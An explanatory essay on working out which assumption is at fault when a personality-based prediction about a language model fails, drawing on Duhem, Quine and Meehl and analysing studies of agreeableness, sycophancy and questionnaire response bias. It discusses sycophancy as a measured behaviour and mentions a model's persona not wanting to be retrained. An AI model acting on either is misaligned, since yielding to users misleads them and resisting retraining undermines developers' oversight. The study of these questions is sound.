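# Finding the faulty assumption when a trait-based prediction about a language model fails

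## What a trait-based prediction is and why its failure is ambiguous

A trait-based prediction about a language model is a forecast of how the model will behave, based on a personality trait that someone has attributed to it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models a prompt describing an agreeable character. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable on a standard questionnaire, but they did not consistently become more willing to adopt a user's opinion when the user disagreed with them. At least one assumption behind the forecast that they would was wrong, but it is hard to say which, because the forecast rested on several and an error in any of them could have produced the same result.

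In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. Much of the work on language models takes its traits from the Big Five, a taxonomy of human personality whose dimensions are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An instrument is a questionnaire or behavioural task that researchers use to measure a trait. Han and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory to collect self-reports, which are a model's answers to questions about its own tendencies. To measure behaviour, they adapted a classic conformity experiment. The model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then received the same dilemma with a contrary opinion from the user, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Researchers call yielding to the user in this way sycophancy.

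The prediction that an agreeable model will be sycophantic began as a generalisation about humans. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of the same pairing in role-playing models, takes the link from research on people, in which highly agreeable individuals avoid conflict, put social harmony first and compromise on their own positions. The prediction also assumes that the model has something the trait can belong to. The usual candidate is a persona, a character with fairly stable traits, preferences and ways of speaking that a language model enacts in its text.

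### How a chat model comes to present a character

In pre-training, the first stage of building a large language model (LLM), the LLM learns to predict how documents continue, using a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting such text well requires modeling the people in it. In one of their examples, a pre-trained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the LLM must track what each of them wants and what Linda does not know.

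Before post-training, an LLM can already serve as a crude assistant if its input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and it writes the Assistant's next turn. In post-training, developers adjust the LLM on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The Assistant is the character whose lines the LLM writes in these dialogues, and the persona a chat model presents by default.

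From this picture, which they credit to many earlier writers, Marks and colleagues draw the two claims of their persona selection model:

1. During pre-training, an LLM learns to simulate a wide range of personas on the pattern of real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
2. Post-training refines the LLM's model of one particular persona, the Assistant, and someone who uses an AI assistant is primarily interacting with that persona.

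In the persona selection model, the LLM resembles an author and the Assistant resembles a character in the author's story. Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs, goals or values to the LLM but sensible to attribute them to the character, just as a reader can discuss what a fictional character wants. They use "AI assistant" only for the whole deployed system. The sentence "this model is agreeable" is therefore ambiguous, since it could describe the network, the product or the character, and the persona selection model supports only the last reading.

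The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* is more careful than the slogan. Pre-training leaves the LLM with a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful? rude? manipulative?), each with some weight. A training example consists of an input x and an output y, and it acts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, the new weight of a hypothesis h would be

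P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h)

where P(h) is its weight before the example and P(y | x, h) is the probability that an Assistant of that character would give that reply. Marks and colleagues offer the comparison with Bayesian updating as a rough one. They think that a strict version, on which post-training does nothing except reweight what pre-training supplied, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

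After training, there is still a distribution over possible personas, which the current conversation and chance can shift again. The paper therefore does not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona in every context, and it leaves open whether understanding the Assistant would explain everything the system does. It does recommend predicting behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do. For example, if Claude, the character, prefers not to answer harmful queries, one can make the trait-based prediction that it will also not want its developer to retrain it to answer them. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Persona Selection Model*, adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default outcome of training and that the company would not know how to produce an assistant without it. If so, it is at least natural to describe the Assistant in terms of human personality.

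The persona posit is the claim that a persona with stable traits exists in the system and helps explain its behaviour. It assumes more stability than the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues does. A failed prediction can therefore be evidence against the posit in its ordinary form while leaving the persona selection model largely unaffected.

### The logic of a failed prediction

Let H be the hypothesis under test and O the observation it is supposed to predict. H almost never yields O by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, which are whatever else must hold for the prediction to follow. The inference from a failure then runs:

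(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O
O does not occur
Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false

A failed prediction shows that at least one premise is false but does not by itself show which, a difficulty known as the Duhem-Quine problem. Here the premises are H and three auxiliaries, so there are sixteen ways to assign true or false to them. The failure rules out only the case in which all four are true, and H is true in seven of the remaining fifteen.

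Forecasts about language models are usually statistical, so the premises make O probable but don't guarantee it. The philosopher Elliott Sober restates the problem to cover such cases in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004). If O does not occur, that counts against the conjunction of H and the auxiliaries without refuting it, and we have to ask how much it counts against each part.

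The physicist Pierre Duhem set out the argument in his 1906 book, *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from that book, works through a test of a claim about polarized light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a polarized ray runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating light and dark bands parallel to the reflecting surface. He built the arrangement, the bands did not appear, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among many other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that the missing bands were compatible with Neumann's claim if intensity was measured by average potential energy instead.

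Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect a patient the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch to examine each wheel. The doctor has to infer where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem adds that a physicist who blames one particular premise implicitly accepts all the others, so his conclusion is only as good as his confidence in them.

Duhem restricted his argument to physics. He thought a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether movement stops can set theory aside while collecting the facts. But he conceded that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer trusts the physical theories that give its readings meaning. Someone who gives a personality questionnaire to a language model is in a similar but worse position, because a thermometer works in a frog much as it does in a beaker of water, while psychologists developed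 their questionnaires on people.

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) extends Duhem's claim from groups of physical theories to the whole of science. W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, argues that our statements about the external world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body". On this view, even logic is open to revision. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation is true. We can also keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by claiming that a conflicting observation was a hallucination.

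Duhem's narrower claim is enough for diagnosing a single failed prediction, since no one would revise logic because of a personality test. Quine's version matters more over a long run of failures. Without violating deductive logic, someone can keep the persona posit through all of them by blaming some other premise each time.

### Why some culprits are more reasonable than others

Neither author thought the choice of which assumption to reject was arbitrary. Quine gives the example of the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone whose experience conflicts with it could in principle revise physics instead, but in practice will revise the belief about the houses, because people prefer to disturb the rest of their beliefs as little as possible. He says conservatism and the search for simplicity guide the choice.

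Duhem appealed to scientists' "good sense" to decide which assumption to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* expresses doubt that this helps much, and its historical example supports that doubt. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When the mechanics also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. Good sense favored blaming an auxiliary assumption both times, but the second time the fault was in Newton's theory, and the orbit went unexplained until Einstein.

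The philosopher Larry Laudan made the most direct attack on the idea that anything goes. His *Demystifying Underdetermination* lists the radical conclusions others had drawn, including Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend's view that successful theories differ from unsuccessful ones only in their advocates' talents and resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan replies that these writers confuse what a person can believe with what it is reasonable to believe. Even if deductive logic alone cannot identify the faulty assumption, it may be able to when combined with scientists' ordinary non-deductive principles of good reasoning.

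According to the encyclopedia, Quine could reply that those principles are themselves part of the web of belief and open to revision, so Laudan cannot simply take them for granted. This seems right about human knowledge in general, but it matters little in an argument about a questionnaire, where the parties share their standards of inference and disagree about whether the questionnaire measures agreeableness. Sober rejects the premise that evidence must always bear on a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions in the same way, and uses a medical test as his counterexample.

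People who study language models also have an advantage over Duhem's doctor. They can rerun the same network with different wording, reordered answer options or no conversation history, while keeping everything else fixed. They cannot isolate every assumption this way, but they can test more of them separately than a physicist could in 1906.

### The four main suspects

For trait-based predictions, the premises most likely to be at fault are these:

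- H, the persona posit: the system has a persona with stable traits, and those traits help explain what it does.
- A₁, the transfer of human instruments: the questionnaire and the task relate to the trait in a model as they do in a person.
- A₂, the elicitation context: the prompt, format, conversation history and setting did not create or hide the result.
- A₃, the choice of active persona: the persona that the model was enacting during the behavioural test is the one the forecast was about.

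What someone gives up in rejecting H depends on whether they held it as a realist or an instrumentalist. Persona realism holds that successful persona descriptions pick out something that exists in the system, while instrumentalism treats them as tools for prediction that need not pick out anything real. The two attitudes can be close, as Quine shows. He regarded the whole conceptual scheme of science as a tool for predicting experience, and physical objects as posits that differ from Homer's gods only in degree, yet he believed in physical objects.

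Doubts about A₁ concern measurement invariance, the condition that an instrument relates to the trait in the same way in two populations, here humans and models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* cites Sühr and colleagues, who question this condition and find that models tend to agree with questionnaire items, a tendency that could be mistaken for a trait. A₁ also includes the assumption that agreeableness leads to sycophancy in a model because it does in people.

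A₂ may be false because trait scores change easily. Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that small changes in context, random seed or temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) can shift them substantially. A₃ can fail even when the wording causes no problems. For example, an agreeable character might fill in the questionnaire and the default Assistant might then answer the moral dilemma, so the experiment would not have tested the agreeable character's behaviour.

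Han and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to something close to H. They write that models lack "intrinsic goals, motivations, or consistent internal states" and that persona prompts change how models describe themselves with little underlying change. By Duhem's reasoning, this conclusion is only as strong as the case for A₁, A₂ and A₃. A critic who distrusts the questionnaire can accept every figure in the study and conclude only that the self-reports never measured agreeableness.

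Confirming the three auxiliaries would not refute H either, because the list may be incomplete. Duhem made this point about the nature of light. Physicists had taken the experiment that counted against particles as proof that light was waves in an ether, until Maxwell showed that it could equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance. Here, one unlisted premise is that agreeable humans would themselves give way to a single stranger's opinion on dilemmas of this kind.

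## Writing down the assumptions and confirming that the prediction failed

Each of the four suspects covers several more specific premises, and it is best to write these down before running the test. Afterwards it is too easy to discover whichever premise would excuse the result. The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote for decades about why his field so seldom refutes its theories, supplied a template. Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) gives the logical form of a test as:

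(T and At and Ai and Cp and Cn) → (if O₁, then O₂)

T is the theory of interest. At stands for auxiliary theories about the subject matter, and Ai for assumptions about the instruments used to control or observe something. Cp is the ceteris paribus clause, "other things being equal". Cn stands for the particular conditions, meaning what the experimenter actually did. Together they imply a relation between two observations.

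*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) describes an imaginary experiment. A psychologist thinks that introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. She tells students that they failed an exam to make them anxious, then shows them ambiguous pictures and scores the stories they tell for a wish to be with others. She assumes that the bad news causes anxiety, that the stories reveal the wish for company, and that nothing systematic pushes the other way. But an excellent student may blame a grading mistake and get angry, which could make the stories less friendly, while a weak student may have expected to fail and feel very little.

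Meehl regards such auxiliary assumptions as arguably no safer than the theory itself. The problem gets worse as they accumulate. If four are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 41%.

### A persona test in Meehl's schema

The agreeableness experiment fits the same template.

| Slot | What it contains | In the agreeableness experiment |
|---|---|---|
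| T | The theory of interest | The model enacts a persona with stable traits, and these help produce its behaviour |
| At | Auxiliary theories about the subject | Agreeableness makes people yield on moral dilemmas, and it does the same in personas |
| Ai, control | Assumptions about the manipulation | The persona prompt makes the character more agreeable |
| Ai, observation | Assumptions about the measures | The questionnaire measures agreeableness in a model, and a changed answer is a sign of yielding |
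| Cp | Other things being equal | Nothing else, such as training against sycophancy, cancels the effect |
| Cn | Particular conditions | The researchers used the stated models, prompts and settings, and the same persona was active throughout |

The transfer of human instruments, treated above as one suspect, is two premises here: that the questionnaire measures the trait, and that the human link from trait to behaviour holds for the model. Either can be true without the other. A model's self-reports might be a worthless measure of agreeableness even though agreeable characters do give way more. Or the questionnaire might measure the trait well while the link fails, because the character is warm and considerate but still sticks to its view of a moral dilemma. Fixing the first problem requires another measure of the trait, while fixing the second requires another behaviour to predict.

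The human link deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Meehl notes that derivations in psychology often depend on unstated steps, some of which involve only "reliance upon the ordinary semantics of trait names". "Agreeable people agree with you" sounds like such a step. In the main text of their study, Han and colleagues support the link from agreeableness to sycophancy with a 2008 article by Daniel Nettle and Bethany Liddle. According to its title, that article is about agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. This ability is quite different from changing one's answer because a stranger disagrees. The best check would be to give the same dilemmas to people who have filled in the same questionnaire.

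The manipulation itself can violate the ceteris paribus clause by changing other traits. Han and colleagues also wrote prompts for a persona high in self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. These prompts raised self-reported self-regulation, but they had an even larger effect on conscientiousness and lowered agreeableness and openness. If such a persona then fails to behave as predicted, one of these unintended changes might be the cause.

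To document the conditions of a test, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends recording the provider, model version, query date, exact prompts, raw outputs and settings such as temperature. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so two people who test a model with the same name a month apart may be testing different versions.

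Meehl and Lee Cronbach had given a shorter list in 1955, in their account of how psychologists validate a test. They distinguished three readings of a negative result:

1. The test does not measure the trait.
2. The theory that generated the prediction is wrong.
3. The experiment did not test the prediction properly.

Cronbach and Meehl conceded that a faulty experiment is, strictly speaking, a special case of a faulty theory, but they thought the distinction worth making in practice. In Meehl's later schema, blaming the test means doubting Ai, blaming the theory means doubting T or At, and blaming the experiment means doubting Cp or Cn. The 1955 list therefore puts the persona posit and the human link under one heading. That is too coarse for language models, because the posit could still be true even if agreeable characters turned out not to yield.

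Cronbach and Meehl advised dealing with the experiment first. A researcher who finds a specific fault in the procedure should run an adequate study and publish nothing in the meantime. Psychologists who worry about unpublished null results would now object to not publishing, but it makes sense to fix the experiment first, since a botched prompt is no reason to revise a theory of personality. Cronbach and Meehl also distinguished the researcher from someone who only wants to use the test. Negative evidence from a proper study gives the user a reason to stop using it, whichever premise is at fault. For example, someone who chooses a chatbot by its questionnaire scores can stop relying on them after such a result without knowing whether personas exist.

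In 2016, David Trafimow and Brian Earp argued that experimental predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions much more than Stanley Klein had appreciated. Klein (2016) objected that well-formed theories specify the conditions of their own falsification. By that standard, the persona posit, as people usually state it, is not well formed, because it does not specify how stable a trait must be, in which settings it should appear, or how strongly. Whoever makes the prediction has to add these details before the results are in.

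The detail most often left out is the size of the expected effect. Meehl imagines a theorist who, when pressed, says that a correlation below 0.35 would hardly be consistent with his theory. The theorist has now said what would count as a failure. The prediction that "agreeable models will be more sycophantic" has no such threshold, so a small positive result could count for or against it.

### What Han and colleagues found

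Han and colleagues ran two kinds of test, and the case that the prediction failed is much stronger in one than in the other. In the correlational test, they checked whether self-reported traits predict the model's behaviour under a default prompt. In the persona-prompt test, they prompted the model to play a character with a particular trait and looked for a change.

Of the twelve chat models in the correlational test, six were small open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and six were large ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared the models' self-reports on the Big Five and self-regulation with their behaviour in the sycophancy task and in three other tasks adapted from psychology:

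- In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones cost them. Turning over more cards indicates more risk-taking.
- In a version of the Implicit Association Test, the model pairs words for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". The strength of its preference indicates bias.
- In a test of honesty, the model answers factual questions, half of which include invented entities, and states its confidence twice. The researchers compared its initial confidence with its accuracy, and its two statements of confidence with each other.

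Each condition had 27 generations, with three repeats for each combination of three system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and three temperatures.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on humans would suggest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If none of the associations were real, about 5% of them should have come out significant at the usual 5% threshold, rather than 24%. So either some of these traits and behaviours are related or the tests made the results look more certain than they were. The predictions failed on the direction of the associations. Meehl has a good explanation for this pattern in what he calls the crud factor, the tendency of everything in psychology to correlate to some extent with everything else. He and David Lykken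 cross-tabulated 45 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, from birth order to religious preference, and found that 92% of the 990 pairs were significantly related. Someone who picked a pair at random and guessed a direction would often find a significant relation and would be right about the direction about half the time, which is roughly how well the human-based predictions did.

The models behind the average differed widely. The small LLaMA and Qwen models matched the human direction in 43% to 50% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance. The sample is also old for this field, since its newest models date from the first half of 2025. Han and colleagues say they studied only non-reasoning models, which answer without long intermediate working. Applying the result to the models of late 2026 therefore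 means extrapolating over several generations, in the direction in which the results were improving.

The persona-prompt test used logistic regressions, which use the model's score to predict whether the agreeable persona was present, rather than the other way round. The coefficient (β) was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness (p < .001) and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). If self-reported agreeableness is one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had the agreeable prompt are about 52 times as high. If sycophancy is one standard deviation higher, the odds are about 3% higher, which is not statistically significant.

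The headline figure is only part of the result. Han and colleagues wrote the persona in three different ways, and the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across them, with significance from none to p < .001. At least one version of the agreeable character apparently did change the behaviour. Whether the change was large enough to match the prediction depends on how large a change one should have expected.

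### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Human traits predict single actions poorly. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and found that questionnaire measures of personality typically correlated with behaviour in a specific situation at only about 0.20 to 0.30. A correlation of 0.20 means the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behaviour. Mischel's critique started the person-situation debate about whether behaviour depends mostly on personality or on the situation.

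The most influential reply, which Seymour Epstein developed from 1979 onwards, was that a single action is a bad measure of a tendency. Nobody would assess a student's knowledge of history with one question. Whether someone is late on a particular Tuesday depends on the traffic, but average lateness over a year depends a good deal more on the person. The effect of averaging follows from a standard formula. If a trait correlates r with behaviour on one occasion, and behaviour on any two occasions correlates ρ, then the trait's correlation with the average over k occasions is

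r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When r and ρ are both 0.20, averaging over ten occasions raises the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.38. The correlation rises because averaging partly cancels out influences specific to each occasion, not because the person has become more consistent.

Anyone making a trait-based prediction about a model should therefore specify whether it concerns one response or an average, and what the average is taken over. Running the same dilemma many times averages out the randomness of sampling, but doesn't show how the model behaves in other situations. Epstein averaged over many days, and the equivalent for a model is to average over a wide range of dilemmas, users and kinds of pressure. Han and colleagues used a set of moral dilemmas, which is better than using one, but they applied the same form of pressure in all of them.

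If humans are the standard, a correlation of 0.20 between a model's self-reported agreeableness and its sycophancy on a single occasion would be a success. It would look unimpressive on a graph, and a small study would probably not detect it.

### How many cases the test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To have 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.20 at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, a study needs about 194 independent cases. With 25 models, the power is about 16%. With 12 models, it is about 9%, so the study would miss a real correlation of this size, which is typical of human studies, about 91% of the time. Twelve models give 80% power only if the true correlation is about 0.73, which is much stronger than personality psychologists normally expect.

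Meehl harshly criticizes studies with too little power, comparing a researcher with 60% power to a chemist who tests for acid with slips drawn from a jar, knowing that 40% of them will give the wrong answer. He says that this problem, unlike most of the others he describes, is easy to fix, because a psychologist can recruit more people. It is harder to fix for language models, because there are few developers and nobody can find another 180 unrelated models.

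Running each model many times does not make up for having few models. Twelve models with 27 generations each give 324 outputs, and 324 independent cases would give about 95% power to detect a correlation of 0.20. But outputs from the same model are not independent. If the question is whether more agreeable models are more sycophantic, running GPT-4o 27 times gives a very good estimate for one model, and the sample size is still twelve.

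How much the repetition adds depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation that comes from differences between models. For estimating an average, the effective number of cases is

mn / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

where m is the number of models, n is the number of runs per model and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With an ICC of 0.8, the 324 outputs are worth about 15 independent ones. The formula is for averages, but the same problem affects a correlation between models. Even twelve is generous as a count, since four of the models are from the LLaMA family and four from the Qwen family, and relatives share much of their training.

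Lin lists this mistake, pseudoreplication, among the common failures in research on language models, along with inflated significance when a model's responses hardly vary. He recommends choosing the unit of analysis in advance, reporting the intraclass correlation, and either averaging each model's runs or using statistical methods that account for clustering. Pseudoreplication makes a positive result harder to interpret, and it makes a null result look more decisive than it is, because readers who see hundreds of outputs assume the study could hardly have missed an effect.

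### Differences between models and changes within one

"Does agreeableness predict sycophancy?" can mean two things: whether models that describe themselves as more agreeable than other models also give in to users more often, or whether a single model gives in more often on the occasions when it describes itself as more agreeable. The two relationships can have opposite signs. For example, people who type faster than others tend to make fewer mistakes, because they are better typists, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

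To compare the results with human expectations, Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model and task. The figures of 64% for Claude and 82% for Qwen therefore come from changes within each model across its 27 generations, whereas most of the human research concerns differences between people. When psychologists say that agreeable people avoid conflict, they normally mean that these people avoid it more than less agreeable people do, not that one person becomes easier to persuade on a day when their questionnaire score is slightly higher.

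It is also unclear why small differences in score between runs of the same model should predict anything. If the questionnaire and the dilemma are in separate conversations, only the shared system prompt and temperature connect a high score to the matching run of the task. The analysis adjusted separately for both, which removes some of that connection. The remaining variation is mostly due to random sampling, which theories of personality aren't meant to predict.

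A very stable persona makes matters worse. Suppose that a questionnaire score is the true trait plus some noise, and that behaviour is half the true trait plus some other noise:

score = T + e
behaviour = 0.5T + u

If the variances of T, e and u are 1, 0.25 and 1 across a varied population, the correlation between score and behaviour is 0.40. For a single model whose persona barely changes from run to run, the variance of T might be only 0.04. The correlation then falls to about 0.04, even though the questionnaire and the trait's influence on behaviour are the same, because nearly all of the remaining variation is noise.

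With 27 independent runs, the estimated direction would be right about 84% of the time if the true correlation were 0.20, but only about 57% of the time if it were 0.04. Most of the models in the study scored within a few points of chance, which is what one would expect whether they had no persona or an extremely steady one. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range. For example, height hardly predicts performance among professional basketball players because they are all tall.

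Han and colleagues report direct evidence that the range was narrow. They compared the six small models with versions that had not gone through post-training, and post-training significantly reduced the variability of self-reports for every trait except agreeableness. They present this as a sign that personality profiles become more stable, but they then test those profiles in a way that depends on the profiles varying. Agreeableness also had the best match with the human direction, at 62%. We would expect this from restriction of range, but it is weak evidence because the confidence interval for every trait included 50%.

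So the correlational result shows only that, in most of these models, small changes in a model's questionnaire score did not forecast its behaviour. It does not establish that the trait-based predictions failed.

### Whether the agreeable persona really failed

The persona-prompt test avoids the worst of these problems. The researchers created the variation themselves, and the self-reports show that it was large. They also compared each model with itself across personas, so differences between models could not obscure the effect.

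For small effects, a coefficient from this kind of regression is roughly the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations. The headline estimate is 0.03, and its p-value of 0.67 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.17. On the human benchmark, a rise of one standard deviation in a trait should raise the behaviour by about 0.20 standard deviations, and the agreeable prompt probably moved the self-reports by more than one. The whole interval is below 0.20, so low power is a poor explanation for this estimate. If the premises were all true and the human link were 0.20, the effect should have been larger.

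The interval is probably too narrow for language models in general, because the persona's effect may vary between models and only twelve were tested. Before accepting the failure, one should also check how often the models changed their answers under the default prompt. If they almost always did, the agreeable persona had little room to increase the rate, and if they almost never did, a modest increase in willingness to yield might not have been enough to change an answer. Post-training had already raised the small models' self-reported agreeableness by about half a standard deviation, so the default prompt was not a neutral baseline.

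The coefficient at the other end of the range, 0.32, is larger than the benchmark of 0.20. By human standards it may not be a failure, although a prompt that moved the trait by two standard deviations should have produced about 0.40. The same trait, models and task therefore gave results above and below the benchmark, depending on how the researchers wrote the persona. This counts against the claim that models never act on the traits they report. It is also a problem for a forecaster who said only that the model would have an agreeable persona, without specifying the prompt.

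## Testing whether the human instrument works on the model

Every self-report score in these experiments rests on the assumption that a psychological questionnaire written for people measures the same trait in a language model. Researchers can test much of this assumption without looking at behaviour, because a trait produces a different pattern of answers from a habit of choosing one end of the scale.

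### What measurement invariance requires

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the formal definition of measurement invariance that William Meredith gave in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X denotes the answers, ξ the trait, y a particular level of the trait, g the group, and F the probability distribution of the answers. If we already know how agreeable a respondent is, learning that it is a language model should not change our prediction of its answers.

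Nobody can observe the trait itself, so researchers test the condition through a model of how the trait affects each answer. In the simplest version,

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is the answer to item i that we would expect from a respondent at the zero point of the trait, λᵢ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists call λᵢ the item's loading. The usual method, confirmatory factor analysis, estimates these parameters in both groups and checks whether they differ. If only the loadings match, the instrument has metric invariance, a weaker condition than Meredith's.

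How much invariance a forecast needs depends on what it compares. Saying that a model is more agreeable than most people requires the item loadings and intercepts to match those of humans. If the forecast compares two models, the items must work the same way in both. Sühr and colleagues warn against assuming that they do, since developers train models on different data.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", an item on the open-mindedness scale of a Big Five questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. The item did not load strongly on any of the other four traits either.

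This comparison is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it looks, because restriction of range lowers standardised loadings as well as correlations. If the variance in GPT-4's open-mindedness across runs were only about 12% of the variance among people, an item that worked in exactly the same way would have a loading of about 0.25. The researchers also had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. The questionnaire also failed in earlier experiments, where the researchers created more variation by telling models to answer as different personas or by setting the first answer at random, and those failures are stronger evidence against it.

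### The case for transfer and the case against

The best-known case for using human questionnaires on language models is a 2025 paper by Serapio-García and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), they gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with more than half a million item administrations in total. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. More impressively, the effects extended beyond the questionnaire, as prompts that described a personality also changed the text the models later wrote, in the expected direction.

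The case against using human tests on models began with much less data. In 2023, Dorner, Sühr and two colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models and found three departures from the human pattern. The models agreed with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Their answers did not form the five groups found in human answers. The five-factor model also fitted badly even where Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of how closely a scale's items agree with one another, was acceptable. In October 2025, Jung and colleagues extended the criticism to tests of sexism, racism and morality. They compared how models ranked on the tests with how they ranked on related tasks, and concluded from the correlations that the tests do not transfer to models.

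*Position*, which first appeared in July 2025, generalises from such results. Sühr and colleagues compare a personality test on a language model to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot is dead. They also point out that a model can easily get a "human-like" score. Human averages on a five-point scale are typically near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A model that gives the same answer to every item will also score near the middle, because half of its answers are scored in reverse. A human-like average is therefore almost no evidence that a model has a personality.

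They conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They argue that without evidence of invariance, we cannot conclude from a model's score on a human test that it has the human trait. They do not claim to have shown that language models lack personality, which they think nobody can prove.

None of this explains why questionnaires that fail in these ways produce such consistent scores. If the items of a scale agree with one another, something systematic must be influencing the answers, but it may not be the trait.

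### Separating the trait from the response bias

A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured how much of the difference between models this bias explains.

The method relies on reverse-keyed items, which psychologists include in questionnaires to detect a bias towards agreement. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less. An anxious respondent should accept the first statement and reject the second, while a respondent who is biased towards agreement will accept both.

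Meyer and colleagues write a single answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, and the respondent's forward mean F and reverse mean R are then approximately

F = θ + b
R = 2m − θ + b

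The reverse mean here is the average of the raw answers, before anyone flips them for scoring. The bias raises both means. The trait raises one and lowers the other. If trait and bias vary independently across respondents, it follows that

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

So a researcher only has to plot one mean against the other for a large group. If the respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. Leaving noise aside, F and R both have variance Var(θ) + Var(b), so the correlation ρ also gives the bias's share of the total:

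Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The researchers applied this to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire on which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They used archived answers from 20,993 people and collected new answers from 56 chat models. Of these models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers gave each model each item in a new conversation, using the same wording as for the human respondents.

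| | Correlation of forward and reverse means, across the five traits | Share of variation due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.69 to −0.82 | 9% to 16% |
| 56 language models | +0.61 to +0.81 | 81% to 90% |

Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, but the share due to the bias is still roughly 78% to 87%. The result also hardly changed when the researchers used only reverse items without a negation, so models' well-known trouble with negation doesn't explain it.

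For a single model, the same two equations can be solved for the trait and the bias:

trait = m + (F − R)/2
bias = (F + R)/2 − m

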